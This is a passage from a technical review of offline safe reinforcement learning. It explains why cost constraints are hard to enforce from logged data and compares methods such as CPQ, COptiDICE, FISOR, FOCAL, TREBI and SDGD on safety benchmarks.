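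Offline, the logs provide direct evidence of cost only for the behaviour policy, and the allowance grows quickly as another policy moves away from it. With γ = 0.99, a model error of 0.01 and policies that differ by 0.01 in every state, the allowance is about 12 times the largest change in expected total cost that one step can cause. If that change is 1, the allowance is about 12, which exceeds a cost limit of 10.

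### Penalising reward is not enough

A penalty on reward discourages the policy from entering unfamiliar states, but it may not be enough to keep the policy within the cost limit. Suppose that policy A has a predicted reward return of 100, a predicted cost return of 8 and a total uncertainty of 5 along its rollouts. For policy B, the corresponding values are 80, 6 and 2. The cost limit is 10 and the penalty weight is 1.

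With a penalty on reward, A scores 95 and B scores 78. Both predicted costs are under the limit, so the algorithm picks A. With a penalty on cost, A's predicted cost rises to 13, which is over the limit, so the algorithm rejects it. B's rises to 8 and stays under the limit.

A reward penalty with a weight above about 6.7 would also have picked B. But that threshold depends on the reward difference between the two policies, which is unrelated to safety. The threshold would double if every goal were worth twice as many points. A cost penalty uses the same units as the limit, so a higher reward cannot outweigh it.

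An offline method that penalises uncertain costs still has reason to penalise uncertain rewards. If the cost limit is 10, a policy with a predicted cost of 1 can have an uncertainty penalty of 9 added and remain within the limit, so it can still pursue rewards that exist only in the model. CAP's planner penalises only cost, but CAP is online, so the robot's attempts to collect such rewards show that they don't exist.

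### Why costs are harder to predict than rewards

Violations are often rare. If one logged step in 1,000 has a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 0, a cost model that always predicts zero is right 99.9% of the time and has a mean squared error of 0.001, but it makes every policy look safe. Giving the costly steps more weight in training helps only if the logs contain enough of them, and some logs contain none.

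Short rollouts make costs even rarer. The car that could not stop before the end of the road takes two seconds to reach it while braking. At ten steps per second, that is 20 steps, so a five-step rollout from the same state includes no cost. The cost critic has to predict the cost instead, and it must have learned to do so from other data.

Many benchmark costs are also binary, with a value of 1 inside a hazard and 0 outside. Suppose the robot drives 2 centimetres inside the edge of a hazard for 40 steps, but the model predicts a path 3 centimetres further out. The predicted cost is then 0 instead of 40, but the error barely changes the predicted reward. Such paths are common under a trained policy because the shortest way to a goal often runs along the edge of a hazard.

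Hazard edges also undermine an obvious way to make the lemma's bound less pessimistic, which is to measure d in metres instead of by total variation. For a robot that moves predictably, total variation is 1 whether the model misplaces it by a millimetre or by 10 metres. Measured in metres, the millimetre error would hardly matter, but the bound would then require V_c to change by at most some finite β per metre. No finite β is large enough at the edge of a hazard, because the cost jumps from 0 to 1 there.

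For binary costs, CAP trains a network to output a score that is positive when a violation is more likely than not. CAP adds the uncertainty to this score, then counts a cost of 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. Highly uncertain steps therefore count as violations. But a step with a 10% chance of a violation and little uncertainty counts as 0. Ten such steps in a row also count as 0, although their total expected cost is 1.

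Averaging the possible outcomes of a physical contact can also hide a cost. Suppose the robot clips a post and is equally likely to bounce 40 centimetres to the left or to the right, with a hazard at each landing point. The average position lies between the hazards, so the predicted cost is 0, but the true cost is 1 whichever way the robot bounces.

Zanger and colleagues avoid one source of error by computing the cost from the predicted state with a fixed formula instead of learning it. This works when the designers can write down what counts as a violation and the state contains the information the formula needs. The formula does not help with the bounce, because the predicted state itself is wrong.

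### What theory proves about the offline problem

The cost simulation lemma bounds the cost of a given policy. Whether an offline algorithm can find a good safe policy depends on how well the dataset covers one. For each state-action pair, theorists divide the share of time the best safe policy spends there by the pair's share of the dataset. The largest ratio is the single-policy concentrability coefficient, written K here. If the best safe policy spends 2% of its time in a gap between two hazards and only 0.1% of the dataset comes from that gap, K is at least 20, and if none of the dataset comes from there, K is infinite.

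*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues that, in problems without a cost limit, an algorithm can learn a nearly optimal policy from sufficient data if K is finite, but no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the behaviour policy if K is infinite.

A cost limit makes it harder to learn from data with such partial coverage. Most of the theory concerns primal-dual algorithms, which alternate between improving the policy and updating the multiplier λ. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025) explain in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* that an algorithm that only maximizes reward can assign low values to unfamiliar policies and avoid them. Updating λ, however, requires an accurate estimate of the cost return for every policy the algorithm tries, including those the data do not cover. Several earlier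 guarantees therefore assumed that the dataset covers all policies.

One solution is to optimise the shares of time directly. Let ρ(s, a) be the ratio of a candidate policy's share to the dataset's share. The candidate's average cost is then the average of ρ(s, a)c(s, a) over the logged steps. Visits entering and leaving each state must also balance, so that some real policy could produce these shares. The algorithm can check this from the logged next states, without a dynamics model. A cap on ρ excludes candidates that the data do not cover. The averages still contain errors, and *COptiDICE* (2022), which uses this approach, reports that limiting the estimated cost can lead to severe violations in the real environment. It therefore limits an upper bound on the cost instead.

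Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, prove both a lower and an upper bound for problems with finitely many states and actions. With I constraints, let N be the smaller of |S||A| and |S| + I. On the hardest problems, an algorithm that avoids violations needs on the order of

NK / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples to come within ε of the best safe return. For 64 states, 4 actions, 8 constraints, K = 10, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, that is 720 million samples, up to a constant factor. Their own primal-dual algorithm, DPDL, is model-free and needs more samples by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ).

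With high probability, DPDL's final policy does not exceed the limit, because the algorithm uses a slightly stricter one. This guarantee requires that some policy can stay strictly below the limit, which is known as Slater's condition. Chen and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can guarantee zero violation without it. If costs are never negative, no policy can stay below a limit of zero, so DPDL's guarantee does not cover that limit.

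For larger problems, the theorems need assumptions about how the algorithm represents values. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) represents them as linear functions of known features and assumes the data cover the relevant features. The number of samples required again grows as 1/ε².

Ko and colleagues' PDOCRL is a primal-dual algorithm that allows general function classes and learns no dynamics model. It needs on the order of K²/ε² samples, and the resulting policy may exceed the limit by up to ε. The proof assumes that the critic can represent the values of every policy exactly, which nobody can verify for a neural network. On eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, PDOCRL was the only method compared that met the limit every time, but its normalised reward was 0.03 or lower on three of them.

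Chemingui and colleagues prove a more modular result for their method, which runs an ordinary offline algorithm (model-based or model-free) on relabelled rewards. The method's distance from the ideal solution is at most the offline algorithm's own error plus a term that shrinks as λ is updated more times. Changing λ changes the rewards but not which states and actions the data cover, so the coverage requirement stays much the same.

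A method can also be both primal-dual and model-based. *Offline Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Pessimistic Dual Value Iteration* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the multiplier by gradient ascent and adds pessimism to account for uncertainty in the data. Chen and colleagues classify it as model-based and suspect that its data requirement grows with K² instead of K.

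Wu and colleagues claim provable efficiency without assuming data coverage. Their guarantee must weaken as coverage gets worse, because no algorithm can learn a good policy from data that lack the necessary actions. The count-based theorem behind CAP does not assume coverage either, but it guarantees only safety. Where data are thin, the penalty may leave no policy that meets the cost limit.

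## How most methods satisfy constraints without a dynamics model

A model-free method avoids simulator errors, but it still has to control the cost of a policy that has never been run. These methods differ mainly in how they keep the policy away from actions whose costs are not in the logs.

### CPQ: treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

The usual formulation limits the predicted cost and keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these two constraints can conflict. If half of a robot's driving logs come from reckless drivers, a policy that matches the logs is reckless half the time. Deleting the reckless drives removes the conflict but also removes many of the highest-reward steps. When Xu and colleagues gave each constraint its own Lagrange multiplier, the two multipliers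 increased alternately and outweighed the reward.

CPQ (constraints penalised Q-learning) raises the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions above the limit, rather than requiring the policy to stay close to the behaviour policy.

To find unfamiliar actions, CPQ trains a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) on the logs. This pair of networks compresses an action into a short code, given the state, and then reconstructs the action from the code. Training pulls the codes of logged actions towards a standard normal distribution, so CPQ flags an action as out-of-distribution if its code lies too far from that distribution. The cost critic Q_c then minimises

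E_log[(Q_c(s, a) − y_c)²] − αE[Q_c(s, ã)],

where y_c is the usual target (the immediate cost plus the discounted cost critic value at the next step) and ã is a flagged action. The second term pushes up the cost of flagged actions, and CPQ adjusts α until that cost reaches about 1.5κ.

The reward critic Q_r uses the target

y_r = r + γ·1[Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ κ]·Q_r(s′, a′),

in which the indicator 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Reward that the robot could only collect through an unsafe or unfamiliar action therefore counts for nothing. The policy maximises the same product, 1[Q_c ≤ κ]·Q_r. With κ = 10, a left turn with a predicted reward of 20 and a predicted cost of 12 scores 0, and a right turn with a reward of 8 and a cost of 4 scores 8. This works only if rewards are never negative, as Xu and colleagues assume. Otherwise a forbidden action that scores 0 would beat a permitted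 one that scores −3.

CPQ's weak point is its cost critic, which it deliberately trains to overestimate the cost of unfamiliar actions. This also raises the estimated cost of similar actions that the logs do contain, and the detector sometimes flags familiar actions by mistake. If every action looks too costly, they all score 0, so the scores can't guide the policy. On the nine MetaDrive driving tasks, Zheng and colleagues found that CPQ stayed well within the cost limit but earned normalised rewards slightly below zero. On CarButton1, its cost was 40 times the limit.

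Xu and colleagues prove that a large enough α raises the predicted cost of every flagged action above the limit, but the proof assumes that the behaviour policy takes each flagged action with some nonzero probability. It therefore covers actions the policy rarely takes, but not those it never takes.

### COptiDICE: reweighting the logs

*COptiDICE* optimises ρ(s, a), the ratio of the new policy's share of time at a state-action pair to the dataset's share, and then derives the policy from the result. The algorithm solves

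maximise E_log[ρr − αf(ρ)] subject to E_log[ρc] ≤ (1 − γ)κ,

along with the condition that visits entering and leaving each state balance. The factor 1 − γ turns the limit on total discounted cost into a limit on average cost. The function f is convex, for example f(ρ) = ½(ρ − 1)², and penalises ratios far from 1, which keeps the policy near the data.

The cost limit has the multiplier λ, and the balance condition adds one multiplier ν(s) per state, which acts like the value of that state. Define

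e(s, a) = r − λc + γν(s′) − ν(s).

This is the advantage of the action, meaning how much better it is than the state's value, after paying for its cost. With the f above, the best ratio is

ρ(s, a) = max(0, 1 + e(s, a)/α).

If α = 2, a step with e = 1 gets a weight of 1.5, and a step with e = −2 or lower gets a weight of 0. Substituting this formula leaves a single minimisation over λ and ν. An ordinary Lagrangian method has to train a critic, a policy and a multiplier at once, each depending on the other two.

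COptiDICE obtains its upper bound on the cost by looking for the reweighting of the logged steps that makes the cost highest, while keeping the reweighted data within a set statistical distance of the original. It then uses this bound to update λ. This guards against an unlucky sample, but it cannot give weight to a kind of accident that the logs do not contain.

*Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the solution is a set of weights, so a further step must extract a policy that visits states and actions in those proportions. The cost limit applies to the weights, so the extracted policy may exceed the limit if it does not reproduce them. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, COptiDICE exceeded the limit on 24 of 26 tasks. They suggest that the way such methods fit ν may be part of the cause.

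### Constrained Decision Transformer: conditioning on a cost target

A sequence model uses no critics or multipliers. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the logged driver's next action. Its inputs are the recent states and actions, plus the total reward and total cost that the driver went on to collect from each step to the end of the episode. The model, CDT, thus learns how people drove when they were about to earn 12 points at a cost of 3, and how they drove when they were about to earn 30 at a cost of 40.

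At run time, the owners choose a target reward and a cost limit. *CORMA* (2026), which describes a later sequence model, explains that the controller starts with these two numbers and subtracts the reward and cost it receives after each step. If the limit is 10 and the robot spends 4 steps in a hazard, the remaining cost target falls to 6, and the model should then drive as the more careful drivers did. The owners can change the limit without retraining, which is not possible with a method that fits one multiplier to one limit.

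Liu and colleagues found that just adding a cost target to an existing sequence model did little to ensure safety. CDT therefore predicts a distribution over actions instead of a single action, and its training rewards entropy to keep the distribution from becoming too narrow.

They also propose measuring a dataset's difficulty by taking the highest reward among logged episodes within the cost limit and subtracting the highest reward among episodes at or above it. For example, if the best safe drive earned 30 points and the best unsafe one earned 20, the difference is +10, and an ordinary offline algorithm that ignores cost may well end up safe. With the rewards swapped, the difference is −10, and maximising reward leads towards violations. In their experiments, standard offline algorithms did well where the difference was large and worse where it was small.

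CDT can fail when no logged drive met both targets, such as 30 points at a cost of 5, because the model then has no example to imitate. It also cannot distinguish drives that avoided hazards through good steering from those that avoided them by luck. Suppose ten drivers steered through a narrow gap on a slippery floor and seven of them slid into a hazard. Given a target of zero cost, the model imitates the other three and steers into the gap, where the robot still has a 70% chance of sliding into a hazard. SaFormer, a related sequence model, adds a check by generating several candidate actions and discarding those whose estimated cost is too high before it picks one.

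### FISOR: learning which states are already lost

The three methods described so far limit average cost. Zheng and colleagues instead built FISOR (feasibility-guided safe offline reinforcement learning) for a hard constraint, with separate objectives for feasible and infeasible states.

Let Q_h(s, a) be the highest value of h, the function that is positive in a violation, that the robot will reach if it takes action a now and then acts as safely as possible, and let V_h(s) be the lowest Q_h over all actions. A state is feasible if V_h(s) ≤ 0. FISOR learns these values with the feasible Bellman operator:

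Q_h(s, a) ← (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), V_h(s′)}.

This critic takes the larger of the current violation and the worst future one, whereas an ordinary critic adds up costs along the trajectory. Repeated updates pass the violation's value back to the states that led to it. The discount factor γ makes these updates converge, and the result approaches the true worst case as γ approaches 1.

Benchmark logs usually record only whether a violation occurred. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, follow FISOR's construction and set h to −1 in safe states and 25 in violations. A state n steps before an unavoidable violation then has the value

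V_h = 26γⁿ − 1.

The braking car 20 steps from the end of the road gets a value of about 20 when γ = 0.99, although its logged cost is still zero. The value stays positive up to 324 steps before the accident. If violations had h = 1 instead of 25, it would stay positive for only 68 steps, and the critic would label earlier states feasible even though an accident was certain.

For a state with no violation ahead, V_h is −1, so a small error does not change its sign. A cost critic has no such margin, and when Zheng and colleagues used one to decide which states were feasible, rewards fell on all eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, including from 0.73 to −0.33 on CarRun.

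#### Finding the safest action in the logs

Computing V_h requires the lowest Q_h over all actions, and that lowest value may belong to an unseen action whose danger the critic underestimates. FISOR uses in-sample learning, which fits the critics only on logged actions. It trains V_h with reverse expectile regression, minimising

|τ − 1[u > 0]|·u², where u = Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s).

With τ = 0.9, the loss weights an error nine times as heavily when the logged action is safer than V_h predicts as when it is more dangerous. V_h therefore settles near the value of the safest logged actions, without any search over unseen ones.

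But it does not reach the minimum. Suppose some logged actions in a state avoid every violation (Q_h = −1) and the rest lead straight into one (Q_h ≈ 25). If 80% of the actions are safe, V_h is about −0.3 and the state counts as feasible. If only half are safe, V_h is about 1.6 and the state counts as infeasible, even though a safe action is available. A τ closer to 1 reduces this excess caution but makes V_h depend on fewer logged actions.

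#### Two objectives, one weighted imitation

The reward critic also learns only from logged actions, using the ordinary form of expectile regression, which favours high values instead of low ones. Let A_r = Q_r − V_r be the reward advantage of an action and A_h = Q_h − V_h its hazard advantage. Zheng and colleagues show that the best policy for their split objective is the behaviour policy multiplied by a weight:

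- in a feasible state, w(s, a) = exp(α₁A_r) if Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0, and zero otherwise;
- in an infeasible state, w(s, a) = exp(−α₂A_h).

The constants α₁ and α₂ set how far the policy may depart from the logged data. If α₁ = 1, a safe action with a reward advantage of 1 gets about 2.7 times the weight of one with an advantage of zero. In a feasible state, an action that leads to a violation gets no weight, whatever its reward. In an infeasible state, the weights don't depend on reward, and the policy favours actions that limit the violation.

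FISOR first learns feasibility and the reward advantages, and neither step depends on the policy, so training the policy is weighted imitation. FISOR needs no Lagrange multiplier, so it avoids the oscillation that multipliers cause.

FISOR's policy is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action through a series of small corrections. FISOR adds noise to a logged action and trains the network to predict that noise, multiplying the squared error by w(s, a). Diffusion helps when good actions fall into separate groups. If half of the careful drivers passed a hazard on the left and half on the right, a single bell-shaped distribution would be centred on the hazard, but a diffusion policy can learn both sides. FISOR uses diffusion to generate only the next action, whereas TREBI and OASIS use it to generate whole trajectories. At run time, FISOR samples 16 actions and executes the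 one with the lowest Q_h.

Both choices lower the cost in the ablations. On CarGoal1, the full method has a normalised cost of 0.83, compared with 2.71 with a Gaussian policy and 4.00 without any training on infeasible states. Without that training, a small error can take the robot into an infeasible state, where it hasn't learned how to limit the violation.

FISOR has no cost limit to adjust, so a user who would accept a few seconds in a hazard in return for reaching many more goals cannot set it to allow that. Zheng and colleagues also note that a small dataset could hurt its performance.

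### LSPC and FOCAL: searching a space of safe actions

LSPC, the latent safety-constrained method of Koirala and colleagues, uses a CVAE instead of diffusion, so it produces an action in one pass. It first trains the CVAE to favour safe logged actions, so that codes near the centre of the code space decode to actions that are probably safe. It then trains a second network to choose codes that decode to high-reward actions, and enforces the safety constraint by restricting that network to codes near the centre.

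LSPC and FISOR both use exponential weights, which magnify errors in the critics. Suppose the error in an estimated advantage follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the weight is exp(A/T) for some temperature T. The average weight is then too high by a factor of exp(σ²/(2T²)). That is 1.6 when σ = T and 7.4 when σ = 2T, so a few overestimated actions can dominate training. Implementations cap the weights, but then all actions at the cap get the same weight, even if their estimated advantages differ.

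Keswani and colleagues' FOCAL keeps FISOR's feasibility critics and removes the exponentials. Its CVAE reconstructs each logged action a as â and minimises

- ‖a − â‖² − k_r Q_r(s, â) if the logged state and action are feasible;
- ‖a − â‖² + k_h Q_h(s, â) if they are infeasible.

The first part of each loss keeps â close to the logged action, and the second moves it towards more reward or less danger. The constants k_r and k_h set the size of the move. Both losses also include the CVAE's usual term, which keeps its codes close to a standard normal distribution. FOCAL thus moves slightly outside the logged actions, where it has to rely on the critics. Keswani and colleagues bound the size of this move for the training targets, but not for the actions that the policy generates at run time.

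At run time, FOCAL samples 16 codes, using a narrower range when V_h indicates that the robot is near the edge of the feasible region. The narrower range keeps the actions closer to typical logged behaviour. FOCAL then executes the action with the highest predicted reward among those with Q_h ≤ 0. On CarGoal1, adapting the range in this way gave a normalised cost of 0.80, compared with 1.36 to 1.63 for three fixed ranges. FOCAL took 1.4 seconds to run 1,000 steps on a walking task, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR.

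Keswani and colleagues tested how often the hazard critic was wrong. On three tasks, the critic had classed the executed action as feasible in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that were later followed by a violation. Bad actions later in the episode may have caused some of these violations, but the critic clearly misses some danger even in data with many violations.

### CAPS, CCAC and O3SRL: changing the limit or the price

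Other recent methods keep the soft constraint. CAPS trains several policies with different trade-offs between reward and cost, then switches among them at run time according to the cost limit. CCAC feeds the limit to the policy and critics as an input, so one set of networks can handle many limits. Like CDT, both let users change the limit after training.

Chemingui and colleagues instead change how the multiplier λ is learned. Their reward-relabelling method, O3SRL, allows only a few fixed values of λ, such as five values between 0 and 5, and chooses among them with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one option and learns only from that option's result. This avoids a separate cost estimate for each update.

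The bandit algorithm, EXP3, starts with equal probabilities for each λ. After each round, it lowers the probability of the λ it has just used, and lowers it more if the policy's value under the relabelled rewards was high. This favours values of λ that make the policy's value small, so if the policy exceeds the limit, the probability shifts towards larger λ. O3SRL trains the policy for only 10 gradient steps per round and keeps the last policy. Chemingui and colleagues varied the number of λ values on six tasks. With only two values, O3SRL met the limit on all six, though usually with slightly less reward than with five.

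The theory behind O3SRL assumes that the offline algorithm estimates its policy's value correctly on average. The method therefore still depends on the logs, even though it has no separate cost estimate. If the critic's training data does not include a certain hazard, the relabelled value is too high and the bandit gets the wrong signal.

### How the methods compare

Keswani and colleagues compared six of these methods on 26 DSRL tasks. They set the cost limit to 10 on Safety-Gymnasium and 5 on BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive, and averaged each result over three training runs with 20 test episodes per run. They left out CAPS, CCAC and O3SRL, which Chemingui and colleagues tested on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, also with a cost limit of 5 and three runs.

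| Method | Safe tasks of 26 (Keswani and colleagues) | CarGoal1: reward / cost (same source) | Safe tasks of 8 (Chemingui and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COptiDICE | 2 (8%) | 0.43 / 2.81 | 1 (13%) |
| CDT | 10 (38%) | 0.60 / 3.15 | 2 (25%) |
| CPQ | 12 (46%) | 0.33 / 4.93 | 5 (63%) |
| LSPC | 15 (58%) | 0.28 / 1.17 | not tested |
| FISOR | 26 (100%) | 0.49 / 0.83 | 6 (75%) |
| FOCAL | 26 (100%) | 0.61 / 0.80 | not tested |
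| CCAC | not tested | not tested | 4 (50%) |
| CAPS | not tested | not tested | 6 (75%) |
| O3SRL | not tested | not tested | 8 (100%) |

Methods that learn feasibility did better in the larger comparison. FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR on 16 tasks and less on 9. CPQ was safe on 12 tasks, but its normalised reward was zero or negative on all 12. A Lagrangian version of BCQ, an ordinary offline algorithm, was safe on one task.

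The two comparisons give different results for the same methods on the same eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, with the same cost limit. FISOR is safe on all eight tasks in the first comparison but on six in the second, where its cost on DroneRun is 2.52 times the limit. On CarCircle, CPQ has a normalised cost of 4.48 in the first and 0.00 in the second. Differences in training runs or settings can evidently decide whether a method counts as safe. The first comparison's averages for the older methods match those that Zheng and colleagues published in 2024 on the 24 tasks that both cover, so it does not settle the disagreement.

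An average over three runs can also hide an unsafe policy. FOCAL's cost on CarGoal2 is 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10, and O3SRL's on DroneRun is 0.68 with a standard deviation of 1.18. Costs between 0 and 1 cannot vary that much, so at least one run in each case must have exceeded the limit of 1. The robot's owners would deploy a single policy and have no safe way to check whether it stays within the limit.

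### What the logs leave out

These methods avoid compounding errors and model exploitation because they never simulate. Their critics learn from next states that really occurred. If a slow, careful drive and a fast one pass through the same state, a critic can combine the part of one before that state with the part of the other after it, so these methods are not limited to copying whole drives.

In each state, methods without a dynamics model choose actions close to those in the logs. Suppose a robot could safely turn into a shortcut between two hazards, but no driver took it in the logs. CPQ flags the turn as unsafe, COptiDICE and FISOR give it no weight, and CDT has no example of it. FOCAL can move only a small distance from a logged action. A dynamics model that had learned how the robot steers elsewhere in the arena might predict where the turn leads, but it could be wrong.

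Missing accidents are a more serious problem for safety. If no logged state violates the condition, h is −1 everywhere, and the feasible Bellman operator returns

(1 − γ)(−1) + γ(−1) = −1

for every state and action. FISOR then labels everything feasible and simply imitates the actions with the highest reward. A cost critic trained on the same logs predicts zero everywhere, and λ sinks to zero because the limit never seems to bind. CPQ would still avoid unfamiliar actions, but it could not tell which familiar ones lead towards danger.

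Keswani and colleagues came close to testing logs without violations by training FOCAL on only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost. On three tasks with a speed limit, the policy still incurred no cost. Its reward fell from 0.81 to 0.46 for a four-legged robot and from 0.83 to 0.27 for a hopping one, but barely changed on the third task. Even these trajectories had average costs of 10 to 19 per episode, so the critic's training data still included violations. Fewer than 3% of the original trajectories were free of cost, too few to train on alone. If the logs contain no violations, the critic has to learn about them from another source, such as the accidents that Xue and colleagues simulate.

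## Diffusion models of whole trajectories: TREBI and OASIS

A one-step dynamics model feeds each prediction into the next, so its errors compound. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a diffusion model to generate all the steps of a trajectory together. Two safe offline methods build on this idea. TREBI uses the generated trajectories as plans, while OASIS uses them as training data.

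### From noise to a trajectory

A logged drive can be written as a table of numbers, with one row per step for the state and action. During training, the algorithm adds random noise to the whole table, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to hide the drive completely, and a network learns to predict that noise. To generate a new drive, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise until a plausible drive remains. After each round, the model writes the robot's current state into the first row, so the finished drive starts where the robot is. The network processes all the rows at once and learns which states and actions tend to follow others, without a separate next-state function.

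This procedure alone produces drives like those in the logs. One way to get better ones is classifier guidance, in which a second network predicts the return of the half-denoised drive, and each round shifts the drive in the direction that raises the prediction. Classifier-free guidance instead gives the desired return y to the denoising network as an input. Training hides y some of the time, so the network learns to predict the noise ε both with and without it. Generation then exaggerates the difference:

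ε = ε(x, no y) + w(ε(x, y) − ε(x, no y)),

where x is the noisy drive and w sets the strength of the guidance.

### Is a trajectory generator a dynamics model?

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) introduces TREBI. The paper classes diffusion models of whole trajectories as model-based because they combine the dynamics and the policy in one objective. *DAWM* (2025) similarly uses the term "world model" for a diffusion model that generates states and rewards, while a second network produces the actions.

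Neither TREBI nor OASIS learns a function that predicts the next state from a given state and action, so neither is model-based under a narrower definition that requires one. *BiTrajDiff* (2025) also lists methods that generate extra training data, as OASIS does, separately from model-based methods.

The narrower definition is more useful here. The broad one would arguably cover even CDT, which predicts only actions, since Lin and colleagues list the decision transformer as a model-based method. A trajectory generator also differs in practice, because it learns the drivers' habits and the robot's physics together. Like CDT, it can therefore confuse good luck with good driving. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that optimising over trajectories is strictly equivalent to optimising a policy only when the dynamics are deterministic.

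### TREBI: planning within a budget

TREBI (trajectory-based real-time budget inference) is designed for cost limits that change after training. An advertising platform, for example, cannot retrain its bidding policy every time an advertiser sets a new target. TREBI also aims to keep every trajectory within the limit, which is stricter than limiting the average cost.

Let p(τ) be the probability of a trajectory τ under the behaviour policy, R(τ) and C(τ) its reward and cost returns, and b the budget. TREBI looks for a distribution q that maximises the average reward, gives no probability to trajectories over budget, and stays within a statistical distance ε of p (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The solution is

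q(τ) = p(τ)exp(αR(τ))/Z if C(τ) ≤ b, and 0 otherwise.

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and α sets how strongly q favours reward. Suppose 30% of the robot's drives are slow and careful (reward 10, cost 2), 5% are fast and careful (reward 20, cost 8), and 65% are reckless (reward 30, cost 40). With b = 10 and α = 0.1, the share of fast, careful drives rises from 5% to 31%, slow, careful drives make up the other 69%, and reckless drives disappear.

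This solution exists if drives within the budget have a total probability of at least e^(−ε) under p. The closest safe distribution to p is p restricted to those drives, and its distance from p is −ln of their total probability. In the example, that probability is 35%, so ε must be at least 1.05. Lin and colleagues consider the condition mild because logs usually come from several policies with different costs. If no drive is within the budget, no finite ε is large enough.

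An abrupt drop to zero probability gives the denoising process no useful gradient, so TREBI subtracts n times the excess cost from the reward instead. At each time step, the controller does the following:

1. It observes the state and fills a new table with noise.
2. In each denoising round, it estimates the trajectory's cost. If the estimate is within the budget, it shifts the trajectory along the reward gradient α∇R. Otherwise, it uses α(∇R − n∇C).
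3. It executes the first action of the finished trajectory and records the cost c.
4. It updates the budget to (b − c)/γ.

The division by γ accounts for discounting. With b = 10 and γ = 0.99, one step in a hazard leaves a budget of about 9.1. Replanning from the real state also stops errors in one plan from carrying over into the next.

#### What the error bound covers

Lin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true cost of a trajectory drawn from the ideal q satisfies

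C(τ) ≤ b + Σₜ γᵗm/√N(sₜ, aₜ),

where N(s, a) is the number of times the pair appears in the dataset and m is a constant that depends on δ. If m = 1 and every pair on a 200-step trajectory appears 100 times, the cost could exceed the budget by about 8.7. A robot with continuous states almost never repeats a pair exactly, so the counts would be far lower. The bound also covers only errors in estimating the cost of a planned trajectory. If the robot skids and leaves the plan, the bound says nothing about the cost of where it ends up.

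A second bound, on reward, does allow for random dynamics. With r_max as the largest reward per step and L as the episode length, it includes the term

(2r_max/(1 − γ))(1 − γ^(L+1))√(Lε/2).

For ε = 1.05, L = 200 and γ = 0.99, this is about 1,780 r_max, but the returns of two trajectories of that length can differ by at most about 173 r_max. The theory is useful when the dynamics are deterministic, because the term is then zero.

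#### Simulated robots and a live advertising platform

Lin and colleagues tested TREBI on seven simulated tasks, including three in which a robot walks or hops under a speed limit. The data came from policies trained without safety constraints. One trained TREBI model handled five budgets, while CPQ and BCQ-Lag (the Lagrangian version of BCQ) needed retraining for each. TREBI violated the budgets less often overall than the four baselines and earned competitive rewards. On a pendulum task, longer planning horizons improved both reward and safety. Setting the penalty n to 10,000 made both worse because a penalty that large disrupts the denoising.

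Lin and colleagues also ran the methods for 10 days on a real advertising platform, after training on about 1.9 billion bids. The policy had to maximise total payments while keeping each advertiser's return on investment above a target that could change daily. TREBI raised payments by 7.15% relative to BCQ-Lag and violated the target in 14.7% of trajectories, compared with 22.9% for BCQ-Lag and 18.7% for the best other baseline. BCQ-Lag and CPQ were at a disadvantage because each was trained for only one average budget. The result is still rare evidence from outside a simulator, although TREBI's violation rate was far from the theoretical goal of zero.

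### SDGD: separating cost from reward

TREBI's second step relies on estimating the cost of a trajectory that is still mostly noise. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the correlation between such estimates and the true cost is weak and unstable on several DSRL tasks. TREBI can therefore apply the cost gradient at the wrong time.

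The SDGD planner gives the cost limit to the denoising network as an input and uses gradients only for reward. The reward gradient can still make a trajectory unsafe, because high reward and high cost often occur together in the logs. SDGD therefore trains its reward predictor on altered returns, in which any trajectory with a cost in its first few steps is penalized enough to rank below every trajectory without such a cost. Those first steps matter most because the robot carries them out before it can replan.

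With a cost limit of 10, SDGD was safe on 36 of the 38 DSRL tasks, compared with 27 for FISOR, 21 for CAPS and 15 for TREBI. Its average normalised cost was 0.70, against 1.94 for TREBI, and its average reward was slightly higher (0.33 against 0.28). When Chen and colleagues swapped the two kinds of guidance, so that gradients controlled cost, the planner exceeded the cost limit on all five tasks they tested, which supports their explanation of TREBI's failures.

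Some of SDGD's safe results are of little practical use because its normalised reward is slightly negative on CarButton1 and CarButton2. The baseline scores again differ between papers. FISOR met the same limit on CarGoal1 in Zheng and colleagues' tests but has a normalised cost of 1.31 in the SDGD paper. On an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card, SDGD makes 2.1 decisions per second and TREBI makes 1.1, which is too slow for a robot that needs ten commands per second unless it carries out several steps of each plan.

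### OASIS: generating a better dataset

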